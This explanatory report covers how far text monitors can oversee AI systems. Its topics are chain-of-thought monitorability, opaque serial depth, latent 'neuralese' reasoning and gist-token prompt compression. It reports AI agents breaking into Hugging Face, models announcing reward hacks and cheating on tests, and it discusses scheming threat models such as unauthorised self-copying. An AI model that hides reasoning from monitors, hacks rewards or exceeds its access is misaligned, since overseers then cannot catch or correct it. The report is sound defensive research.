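# What text monitors miss when an AI system's inputs, memory or reasoning are partly vectors

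## What a text monitor reads and what it cannot

Language models are programs that take in text and produce text. Companies increasingly run them as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, writing and running code, browsing the web and sending messages. Agents make mistakes and sometimes exceed their instructions, so the people who run them monitor them. A *text monitor* is a person or model that looks for misbehaviour by reading only a system's text, which can include its prompt, commands, answer and any reasoning it writes. The monitor is usually another model, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs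 and other evidence.

Developers rely on text monitoring because it often works. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than reading only its actions and outputs. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recounts that after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught them had it been running.

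A text monitor can detect only what appears in the text, and some AI systems keep part of their instructions, memories or reasoning as vectors, which are lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. If the text from such a system shows no problem, it may be that nothing went wrong, or that the evidence is in the vectors. How far to trust the text record depends on how information moves through the system.

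### Tokens, vectors and layers

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, commonly of around 100,000 entries. The model first uses a table to convert each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Everything after that is arithmetic on vectors, most of which don't correspond to any fixed word. A vector of this kind that carries information is called a *latent vector*.

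A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, passes these vectors up through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, the vector at every position takes in information from the vectors at earlier positions, an operation called attention, and a further calculation then changes each vector separately. In the phrase "the river bank", for example, the vector above "bank" can take in information from "river" showing that the bank is not a financial one. The latent vectors a model computes in its layers while processing an input are its *activations*. At the top, an output layer turns the last position's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and feeds it in at the bottom as the next input. Each trip from bottom to top is called a forward pass and yields one token.

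To avoid recomputing every earlier token on every pass, the model stores two vectors at each layer for each token it has already processed. The key determines how strongly later tokens draw on that token, and the value holds the information they take from it. These vectors make up the *key-value cache*, which grows with each pass. The next pass uses both the new token and the cache, but a text monitor can read only the token.

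Models built for hard problems write out intermediate reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. Every token of it becomes input for the passes that follow. *What is neuralese?*, an essay for general readers, compares this to a journal whose entries go back into the model.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere, explains why text monitoring can still work even though the cache carries so much information that the monitor doesn't read. Inside the model, information can pass to later tokens at the same layer or up to higher layers, but never down to lower ones. At layer 20, for example, a token can draw on what earlier tokens had worked out by the time they reached layer 20, but not on what they worked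 out at layer 40, because each layer reads only its own part of the cache. A result from the upper layers can get back to the bottom, where further work can start from it, only if the model writes a token.

Without writing anything, a model with, say, 60 layers can run at most 60 layers of computation in sequence, each using the result of the one before. It can do an enormous amount in parallel within those layers, but it cannot make the sequence longer. If it writes 1,000 tokens, the sequence can reach about 60,000 layers. Researchers have since turned this idea into a measure called *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of computing steps between two points judged readable.

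Korbak and colleagues build on this with what they call the externalized reasoning property, which combines two claims. The first is that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, which follows from the architecture. The second is that people can by default understand what it writes there, which is an observation about current models. A model could in principle give its tokens private meanings, but training on human text leaves models with a strong tendency to use words roughly as people do.

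The same paper gives two reasons why a monitor may find evidence in the text. On some tasks the model *needs* to write, because it cannot finish them otherwise. On easier tasks it may only *tend* to write, though this tendency has already exposed models that announced their intentions in phrases like "Let's hack". The tendency is less reliable than the need, because it could disappear if training changes or if the model becomes aware that it is being watched. Korbak and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of the success of monitoring so far depends on each.

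Monitoring the chain of thought will also miss harms that take no complex reasoning, as Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body, points out. And models can do a growing range of tasks without written reasoning. In AISI's tests with mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had reached about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes such gains to better base models and some changes of architecture, and concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

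A subtler difficulty is that a model may need to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, but not need to mention what the monitor is looking for. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this on medical diagnosis. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, patient records and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They then deleted one item, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the model got the diagnosis right. If it is right in a share *p*₁ of attempts with the item and *p*₀ without it, then at least (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁ of the right answers must depend at least partly on the item. If the shares were 50% and 40%, for example, that would be at least a fifth. To ensure that the written reasoning was necessary, the researchers counted only cases where the model gave the right diagnosis less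 than 1% of the time when made to answer immediately.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers in those cases, and an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason in its chain of thought. Most of the influence ran through the reasoning without being visible in the text. When Bürger and colleagues held the written reasoning fixed and inserted the item only as the model settled on its answer, only about 7% of the effect remained for sex and 14% for thyroxine. These are harmless factors in models of at most 31 billion parameters, and Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when a behaviour requires a long stretch of reasoning devoted to it. Earlier experiments that probably met that condition found almost perfect monitorability.

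### Where vectors can take the place of text

The vectors described so far are internal to a standard transformer. Designers can also use vectors in place of text in a system's input, memory or reasoning.

A *gist token* is an extra token trained so that its activations stand in for a longer prompt. It can replace a page of instructions in the input, and anyone who reads the shortened prompt sees only a placeholder. The instructions are easy to recover if someone has kept the original wording, and harder to recover if not.

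When agents work for hours or days and cannot hold everything in view, many keep notes in ordinary language. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes a comparison with a person who has short-term memory loss and must keep writing thoughts down to know what is going on. That person would work faster if they could remember, and an agent gains something similar by storing vectors, but its overseers then have no notes to read.

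A model can reason in *continuous thoughts*, steps that it feeds back into itself as latent vectors instead of written tokens. The argument from direction then fails, because a result from the top layer returns to the bottom without being written as a word. The method is attractive because a vector of several thousand numbers can carry far more information than one token, which conveys at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000. Writers on AI safety call such inner codes "neuralese". Davies and Bearman note that no developer has confirmed using this kind of latent reasoning in a frontier model, though they see competitive incentives for developers to try it.

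*Partial legibility* means that a system's working state is partly readable text and partly latent vectors. Every transformer with a key-value cache fits this definition, so partial legibility is a matter of degree. New problems arise in systems where vectors carry information that the model would otherwise have had to put into words. Even in those systems, the text may still contain the evidence a monitor needs. If an agent uses vectors to plan a data theft but then types the command that copies the files, the monitor can read that command.

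### What a clean verdict is worth

How much a text monitor catches depends on its coverage and its catch rate. *Coverage* is the share of cases of a behaviour in which evidence of it reaches the monitor in a form it can read. The *catch rate* is the share of those covered cases that the monitor flags. Coverage depends on both the behaviour and the monitor, so one system can have high coverage for data theft and low coverage for bias. (*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses "coverage" for a quality of the written reasoning itself.) *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes a similar division, listing three ways monitoring can fail: the text omits the information, the text contains it illegibly, or the monitor draws the wrong conclusion from a clear statement. The first two reduce coverage, and the third reduces the catch rate.

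The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one run out of 100, and 40% of those cases leave evidence in the text. The monitor catches 90% of the cases that leave evidence and raises no false alarms. In 10,000 runs there are 100 cases of misbehaviour. Forty leave evidence in the text, and the monitor catches 36 of them. It overlooks the other four, and the remaining 60 leave no evidence in the text. Its real recall, the share of all misbehaviour that it catches, is therefore 0.40 × 0.90 = 36%.

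The monitor passes 9,964 runs as clean, but 64 of them are not, so the risk left after a clean verdict is 64/9,964, or about 0.64%. An operator who knew only the 90% figure would expect ten missed cases among 9,910 clean verdicts, or 0.10%. That operator would believe a clean verdict cuts the risk by about 90%, when it cuts the risk by little more than a third. *False assurance* is placing more confidence in a clean text record than it supports, given that the evidence may lie outside the text.

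| Coverage | Catch rate on covered cases | Real recall | Risk after a clean verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (what the 90% figure suggests) | 90% | 90% | 0.10% |
| 40% | 90% | 36% | 0.64% |
| 40% | 100% | 40% | 0.60% |
| 80% | 90% | 72% | 0.28% |

Making the monitor read the same text perfectly barely reduces the risk, whereas doubling the coverage more than halves it, even with no improvement in the monitor.

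Ordinary testing can easily miss the gap. Suppose that the developer builds a test set from old transcripts of runs in which a person spotted misbehaviour. Every case in the set must have left evidence in the text for the person to find. The monitor scores 90%, and the calculation leaves out the 60 hidden cases. A more elaborate score has the same problem if its cases come from the same place. *Monitoring monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, multiplies the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of good cases that it correctly passes. For the imaginary agent, that product would be 0.90 with the transcript-built test set and 0.36 with a complete one.

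AISI built a monitor to find models cheating in its tests and checked it against examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. AISI rightly presents the resulting counts as lower bounds, because if those people worked from transcripts, their examples can't be used to estimate how much cheating left no trace in the transcripts.

To estimate coverage, experimenters need cases that they know about independently of the text. They can create them by planting a cause and measuring its effect, as Bürger and colleagues did by deleting items from patient records. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports on open models that were given misleading hints. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. A monitor that looks for such acknowledgements could therefore have caught at most about 88% of the cases, even if it read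 the full reasoning. A monitor that read only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases that the reasoning acknowledged.

### Unfaithful text

Those models reasoned in ordinary text, so coverage can be low even when no vectors replace text. The readable part can also misdescribe the reasoning, which researchers call unfaithfulness. Davies and Bearman distinguish three forms of it. A model may settle on an answer immediately and then write a plausible justification. It may need the extra forward passes it gets by writing more text, even though the words don't reflect the computation. Or it may hide content in its choice or order of words, where a normal reader would not notice it.

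A system can be partly illegible even when its text is faithful. Every sentence in an agent's notes can be true while a relevant instruction is stored in a vector beside them. A tester who suspects that the written reasoning is unfaithful can change a factor and see whether the reasoning mentions it, or damage the reasoning and see whether the answer gets worse. The tester can also reword the reasoning and see whether performance drops, which can expose content hidden in the phrasing. None of these checks recovers an instruction that the model received as a vector. To recover it, someone has to read the vector or keep a text copy of what went into it.

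Evidence from inside a model does not establish what a text monitor can catch. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied open models reasoning about security flaws in software. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations to detect a property, and also switched off parts of the activations. Both methods gave evidence that the models represented the relevant information internally and that it influenced their behavior. But even with the reference answer, a monitor did no better than one that always guessed the most common outcome. In their other study, on factual questions with a hint from an authority, the monitor correctly told changed answers from unchanged ones, although seven analyses of the models' internals isolated no compact mechanism behind the change.

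## Measuring how much computation leaves no readable text

Counting a transformer's layers gives a rough idea of how much reasoning a text monitor could miss, but the count is unreliable for comparing different designs. A step that rescales a vector might count as a separate layer or as part of the one next to it, and attention takes more successive operations than a simple multiplication does. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a measure that avoids these problems in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They took it from computational complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much work a problem requires.

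### Circuits and their depth

In this theory a circuit is a diagram of a calculation broken down into simple operations. Wires carry numbers into gates, each gate performs one operation, and the result goes on to further gates without looping back. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow gates that combine two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or picking the larger, and gates that apply a smooth function, or one made of smooth pieces, to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output.

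Depth is the number of steps a computation takes when any number of operations can run at once. Adding up eight numbers takes seven additions, but four of them can happen at once, then two, then one, so the depth is three. A sum of *n* numbers has a depth of log₂ *n*, rounded up, so a sum of a million numbers has a depth of only 20. Depth suits the argument about written reasoning, which depends on how much a model can do in sequence. Complexity theorists widely believe that no shallow circuit can solve certain problems that an ordinary computer solves in reasonable time. One such problem is planning a series of actions when each action changes the situation for the next.

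Many circuits can compute the same function, and the function's depth is the depth of the shallowest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters, the values a network learns in training. Without a size limit, almost any calculation would look shallow, because a circuit could be a giant table listing the right output for every possible input. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally infeasible, but any circuit that computes the function within the size limit gives an upper bound on its depth. A researcher can therefore write out the network's own operations as a circuit and measure that circuit's depth.

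To measure hidden computation, the researcher marks certain points in the circuit as readable. The input and the final output always count, and so does every written token in a model that reasons in text. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest path between two readable points that passes through no other readable point. A model that writes 1,000 tokens may carry out a very long calculation, but the computation between consecutive tokens is a single forward pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want AI systems to have high total depth and low opaque depth, so that they can reason at length but have to do it in a form people can read.

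### From nine steps to eleven thousand

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a tiny network. It takes in one number, passes it through two hidden layers of four units each, and outputs one number. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero.

| Layer | Multiply | Add up | Replace negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
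| First hidden layer (one input per unit) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer (four inputs per unit) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

Units in the same layer compute in parallel, so their number affects depth only through the length of the sums in the next layer. Summing four products takes two rounds of pairwise addition. With eight units in each hidden layer, the second hidden layer and the output would each need one more round, raising the depth from 9 to 11. Adding another hidden layer of four units instead would raise it from 9 to 13.

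The same bookkeeping works for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters and 62 layers. In 52 of those layers, attention reaches back over only the last thousand or so tokens, and each layer has a depth of 185. The other ten attend to the whole text, so their depth depends on its length *T*. Each comes to 165 + 2·log₂ *T*, because attention adds up over all the tokens twice. Turning the first token into a vector and the last vector into a prediction adds another 52. The total is

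52 × 185 + 10 × (165 + 2·log₂ *T*) + 52 = 11,322 + 20·log₂ *T*.

The model accepts up to about 128,000 tokens. The base-2 logarithm of that is about 17, which gives a bound of 11,322 + (20 × 17) = 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the bound. The bound also grows more slowly than the number of parameters. The smallest model in the family has one billion parameters and a bound of 4,490, so this model is 27 times as large but its bound is only 2.6 times as high.

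Calculating serial depth by hand can take several hours. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that estimates it from a model's code in seconds, though its estimates for the Gemma 3 family are about 28% too high. The error can be larger for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. The program gives 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 13,750 for Gemma 4 31B, which is larger but conventional. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) attributes the inflated figure to a sorting step that is there only for efficiency and adds nothing to the true serial depth.

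### How depth grows in different designs

Rates of growth are more informative than single figures because they show what happens as developers build larger models and let them reason for longer. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *D* the length of each vector, *T* the number of tokens and *K* the number of continuous thoughts. The formulas leave out constant factors.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows as | Effect of doubling the length |
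|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) | Adds a small amount per layer |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* | Nearly doubles the depth of a long text |
| Continuous thoughts | *K* × *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) | Doubles the depth, if the thoughts double |

A recurrent network carries a running summary from each token to the next. Computation that doesn't pass through the text can move up to a higher layer or forward to the next token, but never back down to a lower layer. With 60 layers and 1,000 tokens, that allows at most 1,060 steps in sequence. Continuous thoughts also feed vectors from the top layer back to the bottom, so 1,000 of them allow 60,000 layers in sequence with no readable text in between. If an agent saves vectors and keeps working with them in later sessions, the length of this unreadable computation has no fixed limit.

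Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) built a model of this kind, called Coconut, and tested it with up to six continuous thoughts in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Each thought takes one forward pass, and every pass after the first starts from the previous thought. If one pass has depth *d*, the sixth thought is therefore at depth 6*d*. The formula of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which multiplies the depth of one pass by the number of thoughts, also gives 6*d*. However, one more pass has to turn the last thought into a written token, so the full path between readable points is 7*d*. If a model as deep as Gemma 3 27B reasoned this way, its opaque serial depth would rise from 11,662 to about 70,000 by the formula, or about 82,000 with the final pass included.

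That multiplication assumes nobody can read the thoughts. The logit lens lists the tokens that the model's output layer would assign to a latent vector. If these lists reliably showed what each of Coconut's thoughts carried, every thought would count as a readable point and the depth would fall back to about *d*.

### Redwood's rule for what counts as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a point is readable. The first is to test whether people, or models standing in for them, can use the information at that point to answer questions about the system's reasoning. The second is to look at what training rewarded. A state is probably understandable if training shaped it mainly to imitate human writing, with little pressure in any other direction. Both methods leave room for argument, because nobody can state exactly how many questions the first requires or how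 much other pressure the second allows.

In September 2026 Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, published a more definite rule. A later version of this work, by Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, calls the resulting measure NLS depth, where NL stands for natural language and S for "separated". A point counts as readable only if it meets these conditions:

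- The model first learned to produce its outputs there by imitating material that people can understand. Code, images and audio qualify as well as prose.
- The outputs come only from the vocabulary it learned in that way, apart from a few markers with a plain meaning, such as one for the end of a text. This excludes continuous thoughts, and also new symbols that a developer adds for the model to reason with.
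- Nobody has altered the model so that it treats its tokens as some other kind of data. A developer could, for instance, convert each latent vector into a long block of text and back again, and the words would then be little more than a code for the vector.
- Training does not send gradients through the point.

A training program works backwards from the model's errors to compute gradients, which it uses to adjust each parameter. When a model writes a token, it picks one entry from its vocabulary, and this all-or-nothing choice blocks the gradients. A continuous thought lets them through, so training can reshape the thought in whatever way helps the next pass, even if no person could understand the result. Sheffield and colleagues think this condition already follows from the others, but they list it separately because they see it as an especially likely way for a model's states to become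 hard to monitor.

A developer can check all four conditions before training starts, given the design, the training plan and the way the model will run. The figure can therefore help the developer decide whether to build the model at all, whereas a test of monitorability can only be run once the model exists.

Redwood also changed the method of counting depth. Its gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may contain up to 10²⁶ of them. Sheffield and colleagues pack pairs of 16-bit numbers together, merge successive steps into one gate and run other steps in parallel. This lowers the bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model from 4,490 to 1,954, without any change to the model or its readable points. A depth is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other depths calculated by the same method.

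For a standard transformer, Redwood's figure is roughly

*L* × (4·log₂ *D* + log₂ *T* + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. A model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of about a million tokens comes to 60 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 5,340. With 1,000 continuous thoughts, the same model would exceed five million.

Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with text reasoning that had a depth above about 17,000. They cannot calculate the depth of closed models, but would be surprised if any had more than twice that depth. The figure of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B comes from Google DeepMind's program and does not contradict their finding on open-weight models.

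Depth has also grown slowly. Among open models, it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. Under a common rule for efficient training, that number rises with the square root of training compute, so depth should rise with the eighth root. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has in the past, depth would grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year and take three to four years to double.

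*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (Arike, 2025) had already adopted a definition of today's text-based reasoning from the researcher Fabien Roger. It allows no path to contain more than 100,000 "heavy" serial operations without passing through text. That limit excludes light operations, so it isn't directly comparable with 17,000. If multiplying a vector by a large table of weights counts as heavy, a 60-layer model with 1,000 continuous thoughts would exceed the limit, because it would run 60,000 layers in sequence, each performing several such multiplications in a row.

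### Disagreements about readable points

Even with explicit rules, informed people can classify the same system differently, and that choice can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. Some experimental models feed back a blend of several likely tokens at each step instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the blends as readable because they consist of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. They also point to evidence that only a few of the blended lines of reasoning matter in practice. Sheffield and colleagues count the blends as opaque because the human text used to train the model contained nothing like them. For a model that reasons in 1,000 blended steps, the two classifications give results that differ by a factor of about 1,000.

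The two groups disagree in the same way about DiffusionGemma, a Google model that passes vectors along with its text. Engels and colleagues calculate that its depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable standard model if the vectors are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable. They argue from experiments that the lower figure is reasonable. Sheffield and colleagues welcome such work but classify the model as having high depth, and they predict that the methods used to read the vectors will become less effective as models grow.

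Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether a point counts as readable will often require judgement, and they describe a way to test the decision. A researcher can replace the text at that point with a paraphrase that means the same to a person, and see whether the model still performs as well. If its performance drops, the model may have been relying on something other than the plain meaning. The test isn't conclusive, because unfamiliar wording can lower performance even when the model was relying on the plain meaning, and some designs provide no way to put the paraphrase back in. Where the classification is in doubt, giving both figures, as Engels and colleagues do, at least shows how much the result depends on it.

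NLS depth also does not capture whether text becomes harder to read during training. When developers use reinforcement learning to reward reasoning models for correct answers, the written reasoning can turn into fragments that people struggle to follow. A monitor could therefore lose much of its coverage while the reported NLS depth stays the same.

Sheffield and colleagues accept this deliberately, because a figure that depended on how the text turned out would not be available before training. They also worry that a legibility requirement would give companies a reason to train the reasoning to look like clean English, which could make it less faithful and the loss harder to notice. They suspect that garbled text will be easier to repair in models of low depth. Under the approach of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, heavy enough reinforcement learning could eventually make the tokens count as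 unreadable. The figure would then be closer to what a monitor can use, but the depth of a model that writes 1,000 tokens would jump about a thousandfold at a point that nobody has defined.

### What could be hidden and what is

A high depth shows that a design has room for long hidden reasoning, which the model may or may not use. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, has an unusually high depth among similar models because each of its 61 layers runs two repetitive rescaling procedures that each add 100, for a total of 61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200. Yet each procedure handles just 16 numbers and contains no learned parameters, so a model could hardly work out a plan there. Sheffield and colleagues call the result a flaw in their definition, but they argue that a developer could easily justify leaving such steps out and that errors of this size are small compared with the jump that continuous thoughts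 would cause.

They find Kimi-K3, another open Chinese model, harder to classify. Part of its attention works through a running summary, which gives it more depth than a normal transformer of its size. They consider this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers. They suggest that a better measure might weight each path by the amount of computation along it.

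The formal definition can also err by making a deeply recurrent model look shallow. It refers to the shallowest circuit that computes the function, and that circuit might be clever but wildly impractical. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that anyone who bases real decisions on the measure should consider only circuits that experts judge natural.

A low depth figure doesn't show how much of its reasoning a model writes down. Developers can train a model to do in one pass what it previously wrote out in several steps, which leaves less of the reasoning in the text without changing the model's depth. Better base models can also solve harder problems within the same depth. Even when depth is low, the text may not mention what a monitor is looking for, as the thyroid experiment showed with a small standard transformer.

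The bound is most relevant to misbehaviour that takes many dependent steps. Sheffield and colleagues give the examples of a model that sets up an unauthorised copy of itself inside a company and one that performs well in training to gain power later. They argue that such a model would have to develop and revise a strategy, and that a model of low depth would have to do part of this in writing. The argument is plausible, but they don't estimate how much depth such a strategy would need, so we can't conclude from either figure, 5,000 or 15,000, that a model is too shallow to scheme without writing any of it down.

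Depth also indicates little about how many models are at work. A single model that reasons in vectors for a week can have a similar depth to a thousand models that exchange vectors for a week, although the group does far more unreadable computation. For such cases, Sheffield and colleagues propose also measuring the total computation done by any set of models that communicate without readable text.

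### Snapshots and explanations

Even a point that everyone agrees is readable is only a snapshot of a calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with text diffusion models, which draft a whole passage at once and then revise it in rounds. If one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next gives 7, a reader can tell that the model changed its best guess, but not why. Engels and colleagues call understanding the snapshots "variable transparency" and understanding how the model got from one to the next "algorithmic transparency". Opaque serial depth measures how far apart the snapshots are, but two systems with equal depth can differ greatly in how well a reader can work out what happened from their snapshots.

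Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that the gap is usually small for an ordinary chain of thought, because language models imitate human explanations, which tend to give the steps as well as the results. They concede that other designs could lose this benefit without any increase in depth.

Sheffield and colleagues share the concern. They classify diffusion models that pass on only tokens as low in depth, but suspect that these models will reason less legibly than models that write one token at a time. They considered adding a condition to limit how much text a model may produce per pass, because 10,000 tokens at a time seemed worrying to them, though a sentence did not. They left the condition out because they do not expect it to make much difference at present.

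### Reporting depth

Most leading models have secret designs, so outsiders cannot calculate their depth. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls on developers to publish the approximate range of depths across their most capable models. Each developer's report would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models from six months earlier, including prototypes that are never released. Redwood includes prototypes partly because a company can abandon an unmonitorable design more easily before it has built a product around it.

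Independent evaluators would verify the figures. They might not need to see the designs, since they could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. Redwood also suggests that companies express depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, using the same method and shortcuts for both. Readers could then understand a claim that a secret model is twice as deep as a known one without knowing whether the known model's depth is counted as 1,954 or 4,490. OpenAI has made a roughly similar comparison, stating that the depth of its current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

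Depth covers only part of the problem, so under the proposal companies would also disclose whether their agents exchange latent vectors or keep shared memories in that form. They would measure how well their models perform without written reasoning, and check whether a new design raises that ability faster than overall ability. This comparison could detect progress that leaves depth unchanged, although the result depends on how hard the testers try to elicit the ability. Outside experts would review the evidence regularly, for example every six months, and run their own experiments.

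Redwood leaves it to each company to publish a policy on how much monitorability it will give up for performance. But the Frontier Model Forum advises that, until methods for reading a model's internals offer similar insight, developers should prefer designs in which the model must write out its serial reasoning, other things being equal.

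## Gist tokens: prompts compressed into vectors

A design can remove readable text from a monitor's view without changing opaque serial depth. Many services put the same instructions in front of every request, and the model has to process or store them each time. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, trained models to replace such instructions with the activations of a single extra token. Computing those activations takes one ordinary forward pass, so it doesn't add opaque serial depth.

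### How gisting works

Each training example has an instruction ("Translate this to French"), an input ("The cat") and the desired output ("Le chat"). Mu and colleagues add a gist token to the model's vocabulary and place one or more copies of it between the instruction and the input. They also change the attention mask, the table that sets which earlier tokens each token can draw on. The gist tokens can draw on the instruction, while the input and output tokens can draw on the gist tokens but not on the instruction.

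The model is otherwise trained in the standard way to predict the output. It can follow an instruction to translate into French only if the gist token's activations carry that information, because the mask blocks every other path from the instruction to the output. Training therefore adjusts the parameters until the activations hold the information needed to predict the output. It does not reward the model for preserving an instruction's wording, or any part of the instruction that rarely affects the output.

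Once trained, the model can compress a new instruction in a single forward pass. The program saves the gist token's keys and values at every layer and discards those of the instruction. Later requests need only the saved vectors and the user's input.

Given an instruction *t* and an input *x*, the original model assigns a probability *p*(*y* | *t*, *x*) to each possible output *y*. The gist model assigns *p*(*y* | *G*(*t*), *x*), where *G*(*t*) stands for the gist activations. Training is meant to minimize the average gap between these two distributions over many tasks and inputs. The average can be small even if the model loses a clause that matters in one request out of 10,000, and safety instructions often concern rare situations.

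### What gisting saves and loses

Mu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B and FLAN-T5-XXL on about 130,000 examples. They compared each with a version given the full instruction, and had ChatGPT pick the better of the two answers. A win rate of 50% would mean compression made no difference.

| Test | LLaMA-7B | FLAN-T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Gist token, instructions seen in training | 48.6% | 50.8% |
| Gist token, new instructions of the same kind | 49.7% | 46.2% |
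| Gist token, instructions written by people | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| No instruction at all, same human-written set | 22.2% | 29.6% |

When human raters judged 100 of the human-written cases, the two gist models won 52.3% and 40.6% of the comparisons. One gist token worked about as well as ten.

The human-written instructions averaged 26 tokens, so replacing each instruction with one token gives the paper's headline figure of 26-fold compression. Those instructions were only a sentence or two long, while agents often receive pages. The other headline figure, a 40% cut in computation, is relative to a system that reprocesses the instruction every time. Most systems already keep the instruction in the key-value cache. Compared with that, gisting saved LLaMA-7B only 0.11% of its operations and about 1% of its running time. The larger gain is in memory, since each cached token takes about a megabyte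 in that model.

Mu and colleagues also show what compression can lose. One instruction was to pick a news category from a fixed list that included "Arts & Culture". For a headline about a Banksy exhibition, the model with the full instruction output that category, while the gist model output "Culture". Compression had preserved the instruction's purpose but not its exact wording. Mu and colleagues warn that some loss of nuance is unavoidable, and say developers should check whether the result is safe enough before deploying it.

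### Later compressors

Later systems handle longer texts and differ in which vectors they keep. *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoCompressors, which read a text in segments and feed the top-layer vectors of each segment's gist tokens into the bottom of the model along with the next segment. This raises opaque serial depth by roughly one forward pass per segment. Gisting avoids this increase by saving only keys and values.

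ICAE, the In-context Autoencoder, also passes its compressed tokens to the bottom of the model as input vectors. *500xCompressor* (Li, Su and Collier, 2024) went back to saving keys and values, and first trained its compressor to let an unmodified model reproduce the original text. It compressed passages of 96 to 480 tokens into 1, 4 or 16 tokens, and the model kept 62–73% of the question-answering ability it had with the full text. An overseer can read the vectors by having the model write the passage out again, but the regenerated text is only an approximate guide to what the model will use. After compressing one mathematics abstract into four tokens, the system regenerated "Kato complexes" as "Kato modules", but when asked about the same phrase it answered with "complexes".

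Deng and colleagues measured how much of a prompt survives compression in a Llama model with eight billion parameters. The table gives scores for the best of the designs they compared.

| Task | Full text | 4-fold compression | 8-fold | 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about retrieved documents | 61.8 | 60.6 | 57.6 | 53.1 |
| Questions about long documents | 41.6 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
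| Exact recall of planted items | 93.9 | 40.6 | 26.9 | 11.9 |

A developer who tested only the first two tasks would conclude that fourfold compression barely hurts performance. Deng and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct the original tokens from the gist tokens. It got 77% of them right at fourfold compression, 40% at eightfold and 10% at 32-fold.

With gist tokens, performance drops near the start of each segment, where the model depends most on compressed material. The model also tends to make mistakes partway through long strings. Its accuracy on a 32-digit identifier was less than half as high for the whole string as for the first four digits. It is also more likely to lose information that doesn't fit its surroundings. Deng and colleagues inserted a sentence about a special food into a document and later asked the model to name the food. At eightfold compression, it succeeded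 50.7% of the time if the sentence was about the document's subject, but only 35.8% if it was about an unrelated "Mr. Tree". At fourfold compression there was no real difference. A safety rule in the middle of a long technical prompt may be similarly easy to lose, although Deng and colleagues did not test rules.

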